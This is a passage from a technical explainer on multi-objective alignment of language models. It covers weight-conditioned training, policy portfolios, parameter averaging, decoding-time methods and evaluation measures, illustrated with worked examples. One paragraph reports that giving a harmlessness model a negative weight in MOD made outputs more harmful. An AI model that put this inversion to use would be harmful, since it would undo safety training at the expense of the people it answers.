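J_v(π_w) ≥ J_w(π_w) − Δ ≥ J_w(π_v) − Δ ≥ J_v(π_v) − 2Δ

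The first and last steps change the weights, which changes a policy's value by at most Δ each time. The middle step holds because π_w is the best policy for w. So π_w is at most 2Δ worse than the best policy for v.

In the egg example, no policy's two average scores add up to more than 1.4. Moving u from 0.5 to 0.6 changes each weight by 0.1, so Δ is at most 0.14 and the loss at most 0.28. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference model, the actual loss from using the policy trained at u = 0.5 instead of the best one at u = 0.6 is only 0.009.

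PALM first reduces the simplex to a finite list of weight vectors. An evenly spaced grid is coarse for small weights. With steps of 0.1, one of the nearest points to (0.95, 0.05) is (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the second weight. Spacing the weights by a constant ratio solves this but needs infinitely many points near zero. PALM therefore uses a constant ratio down to a small cutoff, with zero as the next value.

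For example, two weights might each have the levels 0, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Setting either weight to 1 and the other to any level, then dividing both by their sum, gives nine values of u: 0, 0.11, 0.2, 0.33, 0.5, 0.67, 0.8, 0.89 and 1. With K dimensions and n levels, the grid has nᴷ − (n − 1)ᴷ points. PALM's grid of 14,911 weightings for four rewards corresponds to 16 levels.

**The lazy search.** Training a model at every grid point would take as much computation as MORLHF. As in the earlier egg example, PALM compares the best policy found so far with an upper limit on what any policy could achieve at each grid point. It trains the next policy at the point where the gap exceeds the tolerance by the most. It can get upper limits from convexity and also, by the same reasoning as above, from the distance to a weight vector for which it has already trained a policy.

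The search can leave more policies than necessary, so PALM prunes them. It lists the grid points that each policy covers within the tolerance, then looks for a small set of policies that together cover every point. It keeps the policy that covers the most points, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining points until none are left.

Suppose the tolerance in the earlier egg example is 0.12. Once the search has found A, B and C, the upper limits are low enough that A and C alone come within 0.11 of them at every weighting, so pruning removes B. PALM had to train B to establish that B was unnecessary. A user with u = 0.5 now gets A, which is worth 0.65 to them, instead of B, which is worth 0.70.

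**The size bound.** Kim and colleagues prove that the final set has at most

K · (2 + (6/μ) · log(1/a))^(K−1)

policies, where μ controls the relative tolerance and a the cutoff for small weights. With two dimensions, μ = 0.1 and a = 0.01, the limit is 557 policies. The guarantee is that every user gets at least 80% of the best achievable value, minus an allowance that depends on the size of the rewards and penalties. With four dimensions, the limit is about 86 million.

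The bound shows that the number of policies is finite and how it grows, but it isn't a useful estimate of how many models a developer would have to keep. If each user gives substantial weight to only a few dimensions, a variant of the method makes the bound grow much more slowly with the total number of dimensions. The proof assumes that training finds the best policy for each weight vector, and any shortfall is added to the error.

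The experiments needed far fewer policies:

| Task | Rewards | Grid points | Policies obtained | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Assistant questions | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

On safety and assistant questions, PALM obtained the policies without training, by combining existing models while they generated text. The number of policies grew very little as the grid became larger, which is the main practical argument for the lazy search.

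PALM outperformed evenly spaced or random weights most consistently for larger sets. The researchers tested which part of the method mattered by first replacing its grid with an evenly spaced one of the same size. This generally increased the largest loss, even though both versions obtained about the same number of policies. Replacing the pruning step with standard clustering also made the results worse.

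HelpSteer has 19 reward dimensions, and the researchers chose four that overlapped little. They then tested the same policies on users with weights on all 19. The losses rose only moderately, presumably because the other 15 scores were related to the chosen four. That relationship would not have limited the losses for a quality unrelated to all four.

### Choosing between the methods

Separate models make sense when there are two or three weightings and the developer knows them in advance. A company that serves only cooks at the stove and cookbook writers could train one model for each and test both thoroughly. If it already has suitable comparisons, training with MODPO takes less compute.

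A conditioned model suits users whose weights vary widely or change from one question to the next. It also takes the least time to train, since MAESTRO's single run was shorter than two separate runs. However, good results at eleven weightings do not guarantee good results at the weightings between them. Developers have particular reason to be careful near the ends of the simplex, where one quality has almost no weight.

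A portfolio is better when people must review every model before release, or when users would rather choose from a few models than state their weights. It can require more training than a conditioned model. PALM, for example, trained 11 or 12 models on HelpSteer to keep five. But the portfolio limits each user's loss, at least as measured by the chosen rewards, and reviewers have only those five models to examine.

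A developer could also combine the last two approaches by training one conditioned model and using PALM to choose a few weight vectors as presets. PALM does not need a separate model for each weight vector. However, its upper limits depend on each policy being close to the best for its weights. If the conditioned model follows some weights badly, those limits can be too low, and PALM may stop before finding a good preset for each user.

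## Applying a weighting without further training

A developer can also train for each dimension separately and apply the user's weights only when the user asks a question. The developer can then use the weights to combine the models' parameters, their output probabilities, or rewards that guide a single fixed model as it writes.

### Averaging parameters

Rewarded Soups, a method from 2023, trains one model per dimension from the same starting point and averages their parameters:

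θ_w = Σ_k w_k θ_k

Jang and colleagues similarly trained one model for each of six preferences in Personalized Soups. The preferences form three opposed pairs, and merging one model from each pair produces a model for any of eight kinds of user. A fourth pair would double the kinds of user to 16 but require only two more models. A merged model is the same size as an ordinary one and runs at the same speed.

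The average can miss the best model even in a very simple case. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example of a "model" with two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The first reward is highest at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1), so the equal-weight average of these points is (2, 0). But the equally weighted reward is highest at (2, −0.6), where it is −2.6, compared with −3.5 at the average. The second reward falls four times as fast as the first when y moves away from its best value, so the best compromise on y is closer to the second reward's best value. If both rewards fell at the same rate, the average would maximize the equally weighted reward.

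Averaging can also fail because different parameters can describe the same model. An attention layer, the part of a language model that relates tokens to each other, multiplies "query" vectors by "key" vectors. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that reversing the signs of both leaves every product unchanged. An equal average of the original layer and the reversed one has queries and keys of zero, so it can no longer relate tokens to each other. Models trained from the same starting point are unlikely to differ this much, which is one reason soups need a shared start. Shi and colleagues also prove that, under a KL penalty, the best policy is sometimes not among the possible averages. Averaging therefore can't be guaranteed to find the best policy, but the proof doesn't show how much it loses in practice.

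Bone Soups reduces the problem by training each model on a combination of the rewards. With two dimensions, each model's reward puts weight b on its own dimension and 1 − b on the other. In the example with x and y, b = 0.6 gives models at about (2.2, −0.71) and (1.8, −0.45). Their average is about (2, −0.58), which is almost optimal.

The user's weights then need converting. If b = 0.7, the share of the conciseness model in the average is

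(u − 0.3)/0.4

This share is 0.5 for a user with u = 0.5 and 1 for a user with u = 0.7. For a user with u = 0.9, it is 1.5 and the accuracy model's share is −0.5, so the method has to extrapolate beyond both trained models. It is therefore more reliable in the middle of the simplex than at the ends.

The table shows hypervolumes from experiments with Llama-2-7B. MOD is the method of Shi and colleagues, which combines probabilities instead of parameters.

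| Scores | Rewarded Soups | MOD | RiC | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.08 | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| Helpfulness, humour | 1.12 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 1.24 |
| Faithfulness and quality of summaries | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 1.12 |

RiC had the largest hypervolume on summaries, but only 6 of its 11 weightings gave points on its Pareto front. Xie and colleagues also move the merged model further from the starting model, choosing the distance on validation data. This resembles lowering β and may explain part of Bone Soups' lead. They judged outputs only with reward models and GPT-4. Bone Soups also beat Rewarded Soups in the MAESTRO experiments.

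### Multiplying probabilities

MOD, short for multi-objective decoding, keeps the single-dimension models separate and combines their predictions. Its rule follows from the formula for the best penalised policy. If π_k is the best policy for dimension k alone, then

π_k(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_k(x, y)/β) / Z_k(x)

Raising each policy to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives

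Π_k π_k(y | x)^(w_k) = π_ref(y | x)^(Σ_k w_k) · exp(Σ_k w_k r_k(x, y)/β) / Π_k Z_k(x)^(w_k)

Because the weights sum to 1, the reference probability appears exactly once on the right. The exponent is the weighted reward divided by β, and the denominator is the same for every answer. Rescaling the product so that its probabilities sum to 1 therefore gives exactly π_w, the best penalised policy for the user's weights. The reference model cancels out of the calculation, so there is no need to run it, and the reward models aren't needed either.

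In the egg example with β = 0.1, a uniform reference model and equal weights, the probabilities are as follows.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for conciseness alone | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Best for accuracy alone | 0.003 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Average of the two | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Product of the two, rescaled | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

The last row matches the optimum found earlier for u = 0.5. Averaging the probabilities is equivalent to tossing a coin to decide which model answers, so it rarely produces B, which neither model often gives. The product favours answers that have at least moderate probability under both models. B is the second most likely answer under both, while A and C are each very unlikely under one of them.

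The derivation assumes that every model was trained with the same reference model and β. Suppose the developer trained the conciseness model with β = 0.2 and the accuracy model with β = 0.1. An equal-weight product is then the best policy for u = 1/3 and β = 0.133, so accuracy counts twice as much as conciseness even though the user asked for equal weights. Dividing each weight by its model's β gives the relative weights the product applies.

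Trained models also only approximate the best policies. Suppose each model's log probability for every answer is within L of the ideal. Shi and colleagues prove that the product's penalised value is then at most 2e^C · L below the best, where C limits how far the models are from the reference model. A tighter limit is 2βL, because a policy's shortfall is β times its KL divergence from π_w and the product's log probabilities are within 2L of the ideal. Both limits grow with L, which can be large for long answers because errors add up over the tokens, so that an error of 0.01 per token becomes 2 over 200 tokens.

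### What the token-by-token version loses

MOD approximates the exact rule one token at a time. It multiplies the models' probabilities for each possible next token, picks the token with the highest product, and repeats. Applying the rule exactly would require rescaling the product over every possible answer, and there are too many to list.

In the egg example, "Ten" leads to A, while "It" leads to B or C. If we apply the product rule to each token and sample instead of picking the top token, the answer starts with "It" 80% of the time instead of the correct 68%. Sampling this way gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.20, 0.62 and 0.18.

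The missing piece is a factor that measures how far the models agree about the rest of the answer. For each possible next token, it is

Σ_z Π_k π_k(z | x, text so far, next token)^(w_k)

where z runs over all the ways to finish the answer. The factor is 1 if the models agree completely and smaller the more they disagree. It is 1 after "Ten", because only one answer can follow, and 0.54 after "It", because the conciseness model would continue to B and the accuracy model to C. Leaving it out makes the token-level rule too fond of "It".

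The mistake does no harm here, since B is the best answer for this user anyway, but it can with other answers. Suppose "Ten" leads to a compromise that scores 0.6 on both dimensions, while "It" leads to one of two extremes, which score (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). With equal weights, the compromise scores 0.6 and each extreme 0.45. The best penalised policy gives the compromise 69% of the time. But each single-dimension model starts with "It" 95% of the time, because its highest-scoring answer starts that way. The token-level product therefore does too, and gives the compromise only 5% of the time. Picking the top token would never give it.

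Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may degrade performance. Calculating the missing factor would require looking ahead through every possible continuation.

### MOD's results in 2024

In the original experiments with Llama-2-7B, MOD generally produced a better Pareto front than Rewarded Soups and MORLHF on summarization. On the assistant task, it beat Rewarded Soups on every pair of scores but did worse than MORLHF at balancing harmlessness and humour. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, its overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of the averaged model.

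Unlike parameter averaging, MOD works with models of different sizes, as long as they split text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and one on general feedback. The table gives the percentage of coding and maths problems solved and the percentage of toxic outputs.

| Model | Coding | Maths | Toxic outputs |
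|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 41.7 | 33 | 5 |
| Safety model | 26.2 | 45.5 | 0 |
| General model | 27.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 |
| Combined, weights 0.75, 0.1, 0.15 | 45.1 | 44 | 0.58 |
| Combined, equal weights | 22.0 | 48.5 | 0.01 |

The combination solved more coding problems than any of its component models when the coding model had most of the weight, but fewer than any of them when the weights were equal. The derivation does not cover these models because they were not all trained against a shared reference model, so the weights need to be tuned on test problems.

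Weights can also be negative, as long as they sum to 1. Shi and colleagues gave a helpfulness model a weight of 5 and a harmlessness model a weight of −4, and the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88. Anyone with access to the separate models could therefore use the safe one to make answers more harmful. Averaging the models' parameters with the same weights produced only one word, repeated.

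### Successor features and PAD

The remaining methods leave the language model unchanged and use rewards or values to adjust its token probabilities. An answer's final scores are unknown until it is finished, so these methods need an estimate of the scores that each possible next token will lead to.

Successor features, an idea from reinforcement learning, make such estimates reusable. Suppose the reward for choosing token a in state s is w · φ(s, a), where φ is a list of features that doesn't depend on the user. For a fixed policy π, the expected future reward is then

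Q(s, a) = w · ψ(s, a)

where ψ(s, a), the successor features, is the expected sum of φ from this token to the end of the answer. As with the value vector, the weights come outside the average, so a system can learn ψ once and then evaluate a token for any user with one weighted sum.

In the egg example, the features can be the two scores. If the uniform reference model finishes the answer, "Ten" has successor features of (0.9, 0.4), and "It" has the average of B and C, (0.4, 0.875). For u = 0.5, "Ten" is worth 0.65 and "It" is worth 0.6375. For u = 0.2, the values are 0.5 and 0.78.

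At u = 0.5, the estimate is higher for "Ten", although the best answer, B, begins with "It". The estimate assumes that the reference model will choose between B and C at random, regardless of the user. One remedy is to learn ψ for several policies and use the highest value among them. If one of those policies always chooses B, the value of "It" rises to 0.70. Chen and colleagues adapt a theorem about using several policies to PAD, their decoding method. The theorem bounds the loss for a new user in terms of the distance between the user's weights and the nearest weights that already have a policy.

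PAD itself doesn't store a separate ψ for every policy. It trains a single reward model on comparisons between answers, each paired with a description of what the user wants. This reward model is itself a language model, and the features of a token are the logs of how much training changed the token's probability. At each step, PAD takes the ten likeliest tokens from the fixed language model and picks the one with the highest

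log π_LM(a | s) + β w · log[π̂(a | s)/π̂_ref(a | s)]

Here π̂ is the trained reward model. β multiplies the reward, so a larger β means stronger guidance, whereas it usually means weaker guidance. The formula assumes that the log probabilities for different preferences are weighted sums of the same features at every token. The formula is the token-level product rule without the factor for later disagreement.

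PAD predicts w from the description, so a user can ask for "expert" or "creative" answers, even if those qualities were not in the training data. But because w has thousands of unnamed entries, the user can't see how much accuracy counts, as they could with a weight vector on named dimensions.

The table compares methods that balance helpfulness, harmlessness and humour on the Personalized Soups prompts. GPT-4 judged how often each method's answers beat those from the unguided Llama-3-8B model.

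| Method | Average reward score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.63 | 59% |
| Personalized Soups | −0.09 | 81% |
| MOD | 0.74 | 74% |
| Describing all three preferences in the prompt | 0.18 | 76% |
| PAD | 0.85 | 78% |

PAD had the highest reward score, but GPT-4's ratings favoured Personalized Soups, which had the lowest. Describing the preferences in the prompt came within two points of PAD's win rate. The paper's headline win rate of 84% comes from a version of PAD that optimises one dimension at a time, so it doesn't have to balance them.

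The same reward model can guide different language models without retraining. It raised Mistral-7B's average reward score from 0.53 to 1.20, but Llama-2-7B-chat's average barely changed, from 0.97 to 0.96. Llama-2-7B-chat's humour score fell while its other scores rose.

### Guarding against the worst weighting

When a user's weights are unknown, one cautious option is to prepare for the weighting that the answer would serve worst. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, do this while the model writes. Their method, RMOD, first trains a value function for each dimension, which predicts the final score from an unfinished answer. It then repeats three steps:

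1. **Sample.** The language model writes 16 possible continuations of 16 tokens each, and the value functions score them.
2. **Find the worst weights.** RMOD searches the simplex for the weights at which the best penalised policy has the lowest value.
3. **Choose.** It keeps the continuation with the highest weighted value under those weights.

For continuations z with value vectors V(z), the second step minimises

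log Σ_z π_ref(z) · exp(λ w · V(z))

where λ plays the role of 1/β. This is the convex function that gives the best penalised value for each w, so a simple downhill search finds its minimum. If the minimum is not at the edge of the simplex, the best policy at that point has the same average score on every dimension.

If A, B and C are the three continuations and λ = 10, the minimum is at u = 0.53, where the policy scores about 0.67 on both dimensions. RMOD picks the top continuation, B, instead of sampling from that policy, and B's lower score is 0.6.

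RMOD's choice depends on where zero is set for each score, whereas a choice with fixed weights does not. If we add 0.5 to every conciseness score, conciseness no longer looks neglected, the worst-case u drops to 0.2, and RMOD picks C. A developer who uses RMOD therefore has to decide which levels on different dimensions are equally bad.

Son and colleagues tested RMOD on Gemma-2-2B with helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives. GPT-4o scored each answer on both, and an answer won if its lower score beat the unguided model's lower score. RMOD won 59.1% of the time, and the same procedure with fixed equal weights won 57.6%. With about a thousand test prompts, this 1.5-point gap could be due to chance. RMOD's advantage was clearer when answers were scored with the reward models, which were also used to train the value functions. RMOD still beat equal weights with up to ten objectives,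 but the worst score fell for both methods as the number of objectives grew.

Son and colleagues fine-tuned the model on RMOD's answers. The fine-tuned model kept most of the benefit without the search, winning 57.9% of the time at the speed of an ordinary model. This method requires further training, but only once.

### Rewards without a reward model

All these methods need a trained model for each dimension, or at least a trained reward model. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, get the rewards from prompts instead. For each preference, MATO runs the same language model with and without a description such as "use concise language". The reward for a token is

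β log[π(token | text so far, description) / π(token | text so far)]

Drift uses the same technique to infer a user's weights from past choices. The technique depends on the model understanding the description of a preference, because the prompted model is used in place of one trained on that preference.

MATO adds up each preference's rewards as the answer grows, and shifts weight towards the ones that are falling behind. If R_k is the running total for preference k, the new weight is proportional to

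w_k · exp(−R_k/τ)

With equal starting weights, τ = 1, and totals of 1.2 for conciseness and 0.2 for accuracy, the weights become 0.27 for conciseness and 0.73 for accuracy. MATO then uses these weights to multiply the prompted distributions and a distribution from a prompt that lists all the preferences. Finally, it exaggerates the difference between the result and the unprompted model over 80 small updates.

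The shifting weights can override the user's priorities. If a user starts with a weight of u = 0.9 on conciseness and conciseness gets 3 points ahead, its weight drops to 0.31. The totals also tend to grow with the length of the answer, so a fixed τ preserves the user's weights less well in longer answers. A larger τ would preserve them better. Luo and colleagues also tried a running average that gradually discounts old rewards. On 100 questions, it raised the average score from 2.76 to 2.88 out of 5 and the score on the worst-served preference from 1.87 to 1.90.

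The main test used 945 questions, each with four preferences, and GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows scores out of 5. OPAD is an earlier method that guides the model using one combined prompt.

| Model | Score | Prompt only | OPAD | MATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Average | 3.07 | 2.99 | 3.23 |
| | Worst preference | 2.00 | 1.88 | 2.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | Average | 4.19 | 4.28 | 4.30 |
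| | Worst preference | 3.23 | 3.39 | 3.42 |

On the larger model, MATO's lead over OPAD was tiny. The lead grew when there were more preferences to balance, and with six, MATO averaged 3.88 against OPAD's 3.65. When balancing helpfulness and humour, MATO also responded to changes in the weights more evenly than the other methods that need no further training. Changing percentages in a prompt produced unevenly spread results.

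Luo and colleagues checked the prompt-based rewards against scores from two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Qwen3-8B, the rewards ranked the preferences by how well an answer met them in the same order as GPT-4o 72% of the time and as Claude Sonnet 4.5 69% of the time. The rewards are useful signals, but they misorder the preferences often enough that the weight updates will sometimes favor the wrong preference.

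### Dimensions as players in a game

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from economics in which several parties pay one agent to act in their interests. In its method, CAGE, each dimension is a party and the language model is the agent.

At every token, each dimension j has a list of rewards q_j for the 50 likeliest candidates. It offers a payment y_j for each candidate, between zero and w_j q_j. The language model responds with

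π ∝ π₀ · exp(Σ_j y_j/τ)

where π₀ is its original distribution. Dimension j's payoff is the average of w_j q_j − y_j under π, meaning the weighted reward it gets minus what it pays. A solver adjusts the payments until no dimension can do better by changing its own.

The paper presents this as an alternative to adding up the rewards, which would hide the conflicts between them. The paper also states a theorem that the outcome maximises the user's weighted reward, minus a KL penalty and a further penalty for making any candidate much less likely.

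The egg example contradicts the theorem. Suppose candidates A, B and C start out equally likely, with equal weights and τ = 0.1. In equilibrium, the conciseness player pays about 0.09 for A, the accuracy player pays about 0.06 for C, and neither pays for B. The probabilities become about 0.47, 0.18 and 0.35. B has the highest weighted reward but becomes the least likely answer, because each player gains more by paying for its own favourite. On the theorem's measure, this outcome scores 0.50, compared with 0.64 for the original distribution. The game disfavours the compromise answer in much the same way as averaging the probabilities does.

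CAGE nevertheless did well in the experiments. On helpfulness and harmlessness with Alpaca-7B, its hypervolume was 261, compared with 114 for MOD and 111 for GenARM, which adds up the outputs of the same reward models. CAGE differs from GenARM both in using a game and in how strongly it applies the reward models. With τ = 0.1, CAGE can multiply a weighted reward by up to ten, while GenARM leaves it unchanged. With τ = 0.4, which lowers that limit to 2.5, CAGE's hypervolume was still 219, though on a coarser set of weightings.

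With humour as a third dimension and a different base model, the lead nearly disappeared (7.26 against 7.17). CAGE did better on pairs of dimensions that included helpfulness, but for harmlessness and humour alone, its average weighted reward was 0.81, compared with 0.91 for GenARM.

### Memory, speed and reward quality

The next table shows what each method requires before it can apply a new weighting, and how long it then takes. The timings come from different hardware and language models, so they are only comparable within a row.

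| Method | Needed in advance | Cost when answering |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups, Bone Soups | A model per dimension | Same as one model, after merging |
| MOD | A model per dimension | One run per dimension for each token; 0.12 seconds per token against 0.05 for an ordinary model |
| PAD | One reward model | Two to three times the usual time and about 17 GB of extra memory |
| RMOD | A value function per dimension | 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens against 0.32 |
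| MATO | Nothing | 0.16 seconds per token against 0.05 |
| CAGE | A token-level reward model per dimension | 67 seconds per prompt against 22 for GenARM |

RMOD's extra time comes almost entirely from generating and scoring 16 continuations, since the same procedure with fixed weights takes 3.14 seconds. Most of CAGE's extra time comes from solving the game at every token. MATO's time rises to 0.56 seconds per token with ten preferences, or 0.15 seconds if the prompted copies run in parallel.

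Memory use depends on how the developer stores the models. If the single-dimension models are small adapters on a shared base model, MOD needs little more memory than one model. With adapters, all the methods in the CAGE experiments used about 15 GB. With merged models, users with different weights need different parameters, so a server either keeps several merged copies or merges again for each user.

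With Soups and MOD, errors in a reward model affect the language model during training, so correcting them means training that language model again. With PAD, RMOD and CAGE, a developer can replace the reward model or value function without retraining the language model. But these methods apply the reward model or value function to unfinished text, where the final score is harder to predict, and a mistake about one token affects everything after it. In PAD's tests, stronger guidance improved the scores at first, but helpfulness and harmlessness declined when it became too strong. CAGE's main limitation, according to its paper, is its dependence on reward models.

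Avoiding training saves the most time when few people use a weighting. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, MORLHF took 144 hours to train, while MATO needed no training but took 0.11 seconds longer per token. MATO's extra time would exceed MORLHF's training time after about 4.7 million tokens, or 16,000 answers of 300 tokens each.

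## Checking that the weights have the intended effect

Once a model accepts weights, the developer has to check that each user gets the trade-off they asked for. A drop in accuracy alone doesn't show whether they do, because either the user's weights or a training fault could cause it.

### Hypervolume and weighted reward

The most common summary of a multi-objective model is its hypervolume. The developer picks a reference point with low scores, draws a rectangle from it to each value vector, and measures the total area that the rectangles cover. For the policies that always give A, B and C, the hypervolume measured from the origin is

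0.2 × 0.95 + (0.6 − 0.2) × 0.8 + (0.9 − 0.6) × 0.4 = 0.63

The ranking of two models can depend on the reference point. With the reference point at the origin, B alone has a hypervolume of 0.48, while A and C together have 0.47. With it at (−0.2, −0.2), B has 0.80, while A and C together have 0.88. *Which Preferences to Train On?* puts the reference point slightly below the lowest scores of any method in the comparison, so adding one bad method could change the ranking of the others.

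*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) raises the more basic objection that hypervolume does not correspond to anything a user receives. One extra policy at the far end of the front can raise it a lot even if nobody wants that policy. Hypervolume also increases when unsupported points are added. Adding D to the egg answers raises it to 0.64, although no weights make D the best answer.

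A more direct measure is the average weighted reward at the weights the user requested:

average over w of w · V(w)

Here V(w) is the value vector of the model when it is given w. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this measure needs no reference point. The version in the practical guide assumes that users pick the best policy from a set, which suits a small portfolio of models. Users of a conditioned model get only what it returns for their weights, so V(w) has to be measured with the model given those weights.

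The next table compares four invented models at u = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The first follows the weights and gives C, B and A, in that order. The second reverses the weights and gives A, B and C. The third always gives B. The fourth shifts its answers in the right direction as the weights change, but the answers are bad, with scores of (0.1, 0.3), (0.2, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.1).

| Model | Hypervolume | Mean weighted reward | Lowest weighted reward | Highest minus lowest |
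|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the weights | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.175 |
| Reverses the weights | 0.63 | 0.475 | 0.275 | 0.425 |
| Always gives B | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Right direction, bad answers | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The model that reverses the weights has the same hypervolume as the one that follows them. A wide front therefore shows that different kinds of good answers exist, but not that each user gets the right kind. *Which Preferences to Train On?* calls the measure in the last column the preference gap. It is smallest for the model with bad answers, and the model that always gives B also does better on this measure than the one that follows the weights.

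The lowest weighted reward has the same weakness as MAESTRO's training signal, because it can be low where no model could do better. The practical guide's "maximum utility loss" instead measures the largest shortfall from the best available value. At these three weightings, the largest loss from always giving B is 0.23, which occurs when u is 0.9. For a language model, an evaluator has to use the best result from any model in the comparison in place of the best available value.

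These measures also rank trained models differently. On summaries, MAESTRO narrowly led on hypervolume, but each of the other measures had a different winner. Panacea had the highest mean weighted reward, at 0.67, despite having the smallest hypervolume, at 0.79. Bone Soups' lowest weighted reward was the best of any method's (−0.18), and Panacea's was the worst (−0.62). RiC had the smallest gap, though its mean weighted reward was half of Panacea's.

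### Does raising a weight raise its score?

He et al., who developed MOC, tested whether models respond to the weights in the right order. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of outputs is in the same order as the weights and −1 if every pair is in the opposite order. RiC had a larger hypervolume than Rewarded Soups on both pairs of rewards, but followed the weights less well. For humour and helpfulness, tau was 0.78 for RiC and 1.00 for Rewarded Soups. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it was 0.91 for RiC and 0.96 for Rewarded Soups.

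Their test ranks value vectors by angle, so it can miss a loss on both dimensions. If raising u moves the scores from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.3), the vector turns towards conciseness even though conciseness has fallen. *Beyond Compromise* measures the cosine similarity between the weights and the scores, which treats the weights as a target ratio instead of an exchange rate. With equal weights, an answer that scores 0.1 on both dimensions has a similarity of 1, while B has 0.99.

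The mathematics gives a more exact test. Let π_w and π_v be the best penalised policies for weights w and v. Each does at least as well at its own weights as the other does there. Adding these two inequalities cancels the KL penalties and leaves

(w − v) · (V^{π_w} − V^{π_v}) ≥ 0

With two dimensions, this means that raising u must never reduce the conciseness score minus the accuracy score. If it does, at least one of the policies is not the best for its weights. But the conciseness score itself doesn't have to rise. If the two scores tend to rise and fall together, moving weight from accuracy to conciseness can lower both under a KL penalty.

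### People and unseen reward models

All these measures inherit the errors of the reward models they use. Rescoring with unseen reward models can expose some of these errors, as it did for RiC in MAESTRO's tests. *Beyond Compromise* also uses a separate language model, DeepSeek V3.2, to judge 500 test examples. But scorers trained on similar data can share errors, and He and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence than scores from their reward models.

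A useful human test is to show the cook and the cookbook writer two answers, one for their own weights and one for the other person's, without telling them which is which. If the weights work, each should usually prefer their own answer. Comparing the trained model with an untrained one can't show whether the weights work, because both people might prefer the trained model for unrelated reasons.

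People may also notice changes in qualities that have no score. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) separates miscalibration, where a model changes the requested quality by the wrong amount, from side effects, where it changes qualities the user did not ask to change. For example, a model asked to change a text's reading difficulty can also change its formality. In some model families, including o1 and o3, larger or newer models were better calibrated but had nearly as many side effects. A developer can look for side effects by scoring a few qualities that have no weight.

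### The covariance law

A score can fall during training even if its weight is positive. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) explains this with a rule about covariance. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if they tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low.

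Let s(y) be the weighted reward of answer y. A small training step of size η changes the policy π to

π⁺(y) = π(y) · exp(η s(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the formula for the best penalised policy, with the current policy as the reference model and η in place of 1/β. For small η, it is approximately

π⁺(y) ≈ π(y) · [1 + η(s(y) − s̄)]

where s̄ is the average weighted reward. Multiplying by the score r_k(y) and adding up over all answers gives the change in that score's average:

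change in average r_k ≈ η Σ_y π(y) · (s(y) − s̄) · r_k(y) = η Cov(r_k, s)

So in a small enough step, a score rises if its covariance with the weighted reward is positive and falls if it is negative. With several prompts, the covariance is the average over prompts. Because s is a weighted sum, the covariance splits into

Cov(r_k, s) = w_k Var(r_k) + Σ_{j≠k} w_j Cov(r_k, r_j)

The first term is never negative, so a score falls only if the other dimensions pull against it strongly enough.

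If the policy gives A, B and C equally often and the weights are equal, the average accuracy is 0.717 and the average weighted reward is 0.642.

| Answer | Accuracy minus its average | Weighted reward minus its average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.317 | 0.008 | −0.0026 |
| B | 0.083 | 0.058 | 0.0049 |
| C | 0.233 | −0.067 | −0.0156 |

The average of the products is about −0.0044, so accuracy should fall. This is mainly because C, the most accurate answer, has the lowest weighted reward, so training makes it rarer. The covariance for conciseness is about 0.0097, so conciseness should rise.

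The penalised optimum at β = 0.1 corresponds to a much larger step, η = 10. Accuracy falls to about 0.695, conciseness rises from 0.567 to 0.636, and the weighted reward rises from 0.642 to 0.665. The rule correctly predicts that accuracy falls, but it predicts a fall of 0.044 when the actual fall is 0.022.

The sign can also change during training. Once C is rare, the main choice is between A and B, and B is better on both accuracy and weighted reward. Accuracy is lowest near β = 0.1. As β falls further, accuracy rises towards 0.8, which is above its starting value.

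### Which falls need fixing

A user with equal weights gains more from the extra conciseness than they lose from the fall in accuracy from 0.717 to 0.695. No policy does better for them under this penalty, so the lower accuracy is not a fault.

Now suppose training ended with conciseness at 0.60 and accuracy at 0.65. Conciseness has again risen and accuracy fallen, but the weighted reward is 0.625, lower than before training. The penalised optimum is better on both dimensions, so this model is below the Pareto front.

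The covariance law helps to tell the two cases apart. The covariance of the weighted reward with itself is its variance, which is never negative, so a small step that works as intended can't lower the weighted reward. If the weighted reward falls on the training prompts, the cause is more likely to be noisy estimates, steps that are too large, or the KL penalty pulling the model back towards the reference.

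A model whose weighted reward has risen may still not be on the Pareto front, since training might have stopped early or missed a better policy. Nobody can map the whole front for a language model, but a developer can check whether an earlier version, a separately trained model or a model trained for other weights is better on every dimension.

### Interference in trained models

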